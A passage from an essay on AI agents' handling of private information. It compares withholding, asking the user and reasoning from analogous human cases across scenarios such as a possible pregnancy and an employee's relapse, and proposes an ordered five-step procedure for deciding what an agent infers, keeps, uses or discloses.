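| Case | Withholding by default | Asking the user | Reasoning from a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah may be pregnant | Keeps the secret but books an awkward weekend | Reveals the pregnancy | Chooses a place that also suits people who don't drink |
| Her brother plans to give her isotretinoin | May allow severe harm | Reveals the suspicion | Gives a pharmacist's usual warning |
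| A landlord asks about Owen | Leaves out the illness, and probably the advert | Reveals the illness | Leaves out the illness and reports the advert |
| Owen asks about himself | Leaves him unaware that his account is traceable | Works if the agent asks before searching | Tells him privately, like a credit report |
| Samir relapsed | Leaves it out of the proposal but may still use it | Brings the relapse into the decision | Compares work records only |
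| Samir asked for lighter work | Passes on his request | Confirms that the request still stands | Acts on the request without giving the reason |

Reasoning from a similar case gives the best result in nearly every row, but the test slightly favors it because each case has a fairly close human counterpart. The reasoning also depends on choosing that counterpart well. An agent that compared itself to a librarian, for example, would have told the landlord about Owen's illness.

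The cases also put asking at a disadvantage, because in most of them the information is about someone other than the user. But in the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard, asking him one question would have prevented the problem.

Withholding protected the secret in all three original cases and usually had only minor drawbacks. It failed seriously when someone was in danger and when the information was about the user. An agent that made exceptions for those situations could therefore withhold safely, but it would be less helpful to Hannah and the landlord, and it might still use Samir's relapse against him.

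### An ordered procedure

An agent can use each of the three responses where it works best. The following procedure draws on the arguments for and against each one, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check whether a norm covers this exact flow, including the duty to warn someone in danger. If one does, follow it unless there is a strong reason not to.
2. If none does, decide separately whether to draw a conclusion, keep it, use it or tell anyone.
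3. For each act that is still in doubt, find the nearest case that has a norm and check whether the reason for the norm applies. If no case is close, weigh the interests, values and social purposes directly.
4. If a missing fact would settle the matter, ask for it, but only ask someone who is entitled to answer, and only if the question discloses nothing to anyone who might see it.
5. Otherwise, take the least revealing action that still does the task, without lying.

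The agent has to check for norms repeatedly during a task. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. For the vineyard weekend, the agent would check when it books, when it writes to the family and when it saves its notes.

The second step lets the agent reach different answers for different actions. The agent can hardly avoid concluding that Hannah is pregnant, and it may use that to choose a vineyard, but it shouldn't save the conclusion or tell anyone. With Owen, it shouldn't look for anonymous accounts in the first place. With Samir, it may keep the note to give the user more advice about supporting him, but it shouldn't use the note to rank him.

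The agent asks only after making the comparison, because the comparison helps to show who is entitled to answer. A pregnant woman decides who hears her news, so the agent may not ask Hannah's brother. PrivacyFlow also leaves asking until late, but it always asks the user. Staab and colleagues require only that the question not repeat the secret to an outsider. That wouldn't help Hannah, because her brother isn't an outsider but is the person who shouldn't find out.

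For the last step, Xiao and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is to ask how much information is enough for the purpose. The agent can apply it without using the cover stories they recommend. In about half of the 200 failures that Staab and colleagues traced, the agent failed this test by choosing more revealing content than the task needed. For example, one agent sent an exact street address to someone who only needed to confirm a ZIP code.

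The agent should also consider what a reader could work out from its message. Taraz and colleagues found that agents tended to check only for explicit names before posting. An agent could check that it hadn't named Bob, then announce in a channel Bob read that "the pairing" on a task was a hard constraint.

### When the procedure recommends Samir

The procedure can lead to an uncomfortable result. Suppose Samir never asked for lighter work, and the new project involves four months of late nights and client dinners with plenty of wine. His record is still the best of the three. The user isn't entitled to decide whether his relapse should count, and the agent can't ask Samir without revealing that the user told it about the relapse. So the agent compares the work records and proposes him. If the pressure makes his drinking worse, the agent will have recommended him for the job despite having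 a note about his relapse.

The agent can reduce the risk without mentioning the relapse by suggesting that the user ask all three candidates whether they want the job and what would make it manageable. Samir could then decline, or ask a colleague to take the dinners. The agent should also tell her that it compared only the candidates' work, not personal matters, so that she doesn't assume it has considered whether Samir is well enough.

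This may not protect him. He might accept because he wants the promotion, or because he fears refusing would raise questions. Someone who puts his welfare first could reasonably say the agent should just remind the user. She already knows about the relapse and cares about him, so a private reminder would reveal nothing.

The best reply is about fairness rather than secrecy. She would get the reminder while deciding about his career, and he would have no chance to respond. He might have recovered since March, and the agent has no newer information. If agents routinely gave such reminders, people who relapse would also learn not to confide in colleagues, and would lose their support.

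That reply is convincing when Samir would bear most of the harm himself, because adults may take on work that is bad for them. It is much weaker when others could get hurt. If Samir's job involved operating a crane and the agent had good reason to think he was drinking at work, the agent should point out the danger under the first step. Many jobs fall between these two cases, such as managing a frightened client's savings, and people who followed all five steps could still disagree about whether the agent should speak.
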